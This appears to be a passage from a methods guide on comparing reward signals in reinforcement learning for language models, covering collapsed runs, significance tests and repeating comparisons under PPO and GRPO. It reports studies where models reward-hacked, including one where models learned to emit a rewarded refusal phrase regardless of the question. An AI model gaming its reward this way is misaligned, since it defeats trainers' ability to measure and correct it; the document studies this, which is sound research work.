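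Gadetsky and colleagues scored some collapsed runs at the last checkpoint before reward hacking, but they saved a checkpoint only every 50 updates, so whether an arm got a score depended partly on the saving interval. Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at around update 30 with supervised process rewards, before any checkpoint had been saved, and at around update 100 with unsupervised process rewards, when an earlier checkpoint was available to score.

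Scoring the last healthy checkpoint shows how good the model could be if someone stopped training in time, but not what a team would get by following the recipe to the end. Choosing that checkpoint also requires someone to notice the collapse, which may be difficult in an arm without a verifier.

Suppose three runs in one arm score 48, 50 and 2. The average of all three is 33, which is far from every score, and averaging only the two healthy runs gives 49 and hides the failure. It is clearer to report that two of three runs finished, with scores of 48 and 50, and that the third collapsed at step 140 and scored 2. The experimenter can report the score of the collapsed run's last healthy checkpoint separately. A permutation test on ranks can include the collapsed run as the worst result, and its exact score won't affect the test.

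Before training, the experimenter should write down a definition of collapse that applies to every arm. It might be a fall of more than 20 points in accuracy on a development set, or empty responses to more than 10% of prompts. If a run stops because a machine fails, the experimenter can restart it with the same seed. But replacing a collapsed run with one that uses a new seed would bias the result.

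Comparing collapse rates also requires enough runs. With three runs per arm, Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.10 even if every run collapses in one arm and none do in the other, for the same reason as the permutation test above.

### Repeating the comparison under a second algorithm

A difference between two rewards under GRPO may not hold under PPO. Unlike GRPO, PPO can still update when every response to a prompt gets the same score, so a verifier may gain more than a reward model from the switch. To check this, the experimenter has to run both rewards under both algorithms. Testing several algorithms with one reward can show which algorithm works best with that reward, but not whether the ranking of the rewards would change.

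Cheng and colleagues compared four ways of calculating advantages in PURE, including GRPO's and PPO's, but only for the arm that combined process rewards with a verifier. All four performed similarly for the first 150 steps. One of them, REINFORCE++, became unstable at around step 220, and PPO's value model made each forward and backward pass take about 30% longer. The comparison is good evidence that the combined reward works with several algorithms, but it doesn't show whether that reward would still beat the verifier alone under each of them.

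Yao and colleagues also used a single reward when they compared algorithms. It gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase, 1 point for other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else, whatever the question. The outside judge then measured how often the trained models' responses were reward hacking:

| Algorithm | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
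| DAPO | 67.2% | 48.5% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 48–53% across the three sizes | | |
| RLOO | 67–68% across the three sizes | | |

DAPO was about as easy to exploit as RLOO in the smallest model and about as resistant as GRPO in the largest. The best algorithm for an unreliable reward may therefore depend on the model's size, although Yao and colleagues report no repeated training runs.

They suggest that GRPO resists hacking because its normalisation weakens extreme rewards. Suppose one of eight responses uses the exact phrase and gets 5, while the others get −1. GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38. RLOO, in its standard form, gives +6.00 and −0.86. The signs are the same, but RLOO's advantages are 2.3 times as large, so RLOO may simply have moved further towards the same exploit in the same number of steps. The RLOO runs also put the KL penalty inside the reward, which could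 also explain the difference.

*Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla et al., 2024) varied both the algorithm and the reward. It compared PPO with expert iteration, which samples answers, keeps the good ones and fine-tunes the model on them, and with return-conditioned learning, which trains the model to write answers of a requested quality. It used sparse and dense rewards, from rules and from a learned reward model. The algorithms performed about equally well overall, with expert iteration best in most cases. The gap between two particular rewards could still differ from one algorithm to another.

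The drawer robot provides a direct check of that gap. In the smaller version described earlier, which trained only the choice among 24 noise inputs, Luo and colleagues used both rewards under both algorithms, with three PPO runs and two GRPO runs per reward. The table combines the runs for each algorithm and gives the percentage of test attempts:

| Algorithm and outcome | Before training | Robometer | Task completion |
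|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, success | 22 | 7 | 64 |
| PPO, wrong-object failure | 20 | 83 | 9 |
| GRPO, success | 17 | 6 | 88 |
| GRPO, wrong-object failure | 17 | 84 | 1 |

The task-completion reward did far better than Robometer under both algorithms, so the ranking doesn't depend on the choice between PPO and GRPO here. But Robometer lowered the success rate in these runs, while it raised success by 10 points when PPO trained the whole policy, from a different starting policy. The increase in wrong-object failures appeared in both versions of the experiment.

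For a language model, the smallest useful check is to repeat the two most important arms under a second algorithm, which adds six runs at three runs per arm. If the first algorithm is GRPO, PPO is a good second one because it treats tied groups differently, whereas a close variant of GRPO might share its weakness. Both arms need the same tuning budget under the new algorithm.

The change in the gap between the two rewards from one algorithm to the other is an interaction, and its standard error is 1.73 points if the standard deviation across runs is 1.5 points. Six extra runs can show whether a 10-point lead persists, but not whether a 3-point lead has shrunk to 1 point. If the ranking of the rewards reverses, the experimenter should report a separate result for each algorithm instead of averaging them.

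### Questions for judging a published comparison

- Did any arm train on the grader behind the headline score, or on a closely related one?
- Who or what chose the checkpoints, and on which questions?
- Which kinds of failure became more common, even if the average score rose?
- How many times did the team train each arm, and do the error bars include differences between training runs?
- Is the claimed effect a difference between two arms or an interaction, and are there enough runs to measure it?
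- Would the ranking change if training had stopped earlier or later?
- How many runs collapsed, and how did the averages treat them?
- Did the team compare the same rewards under a second algorithm, or only try a second algorithm with the winning reward?
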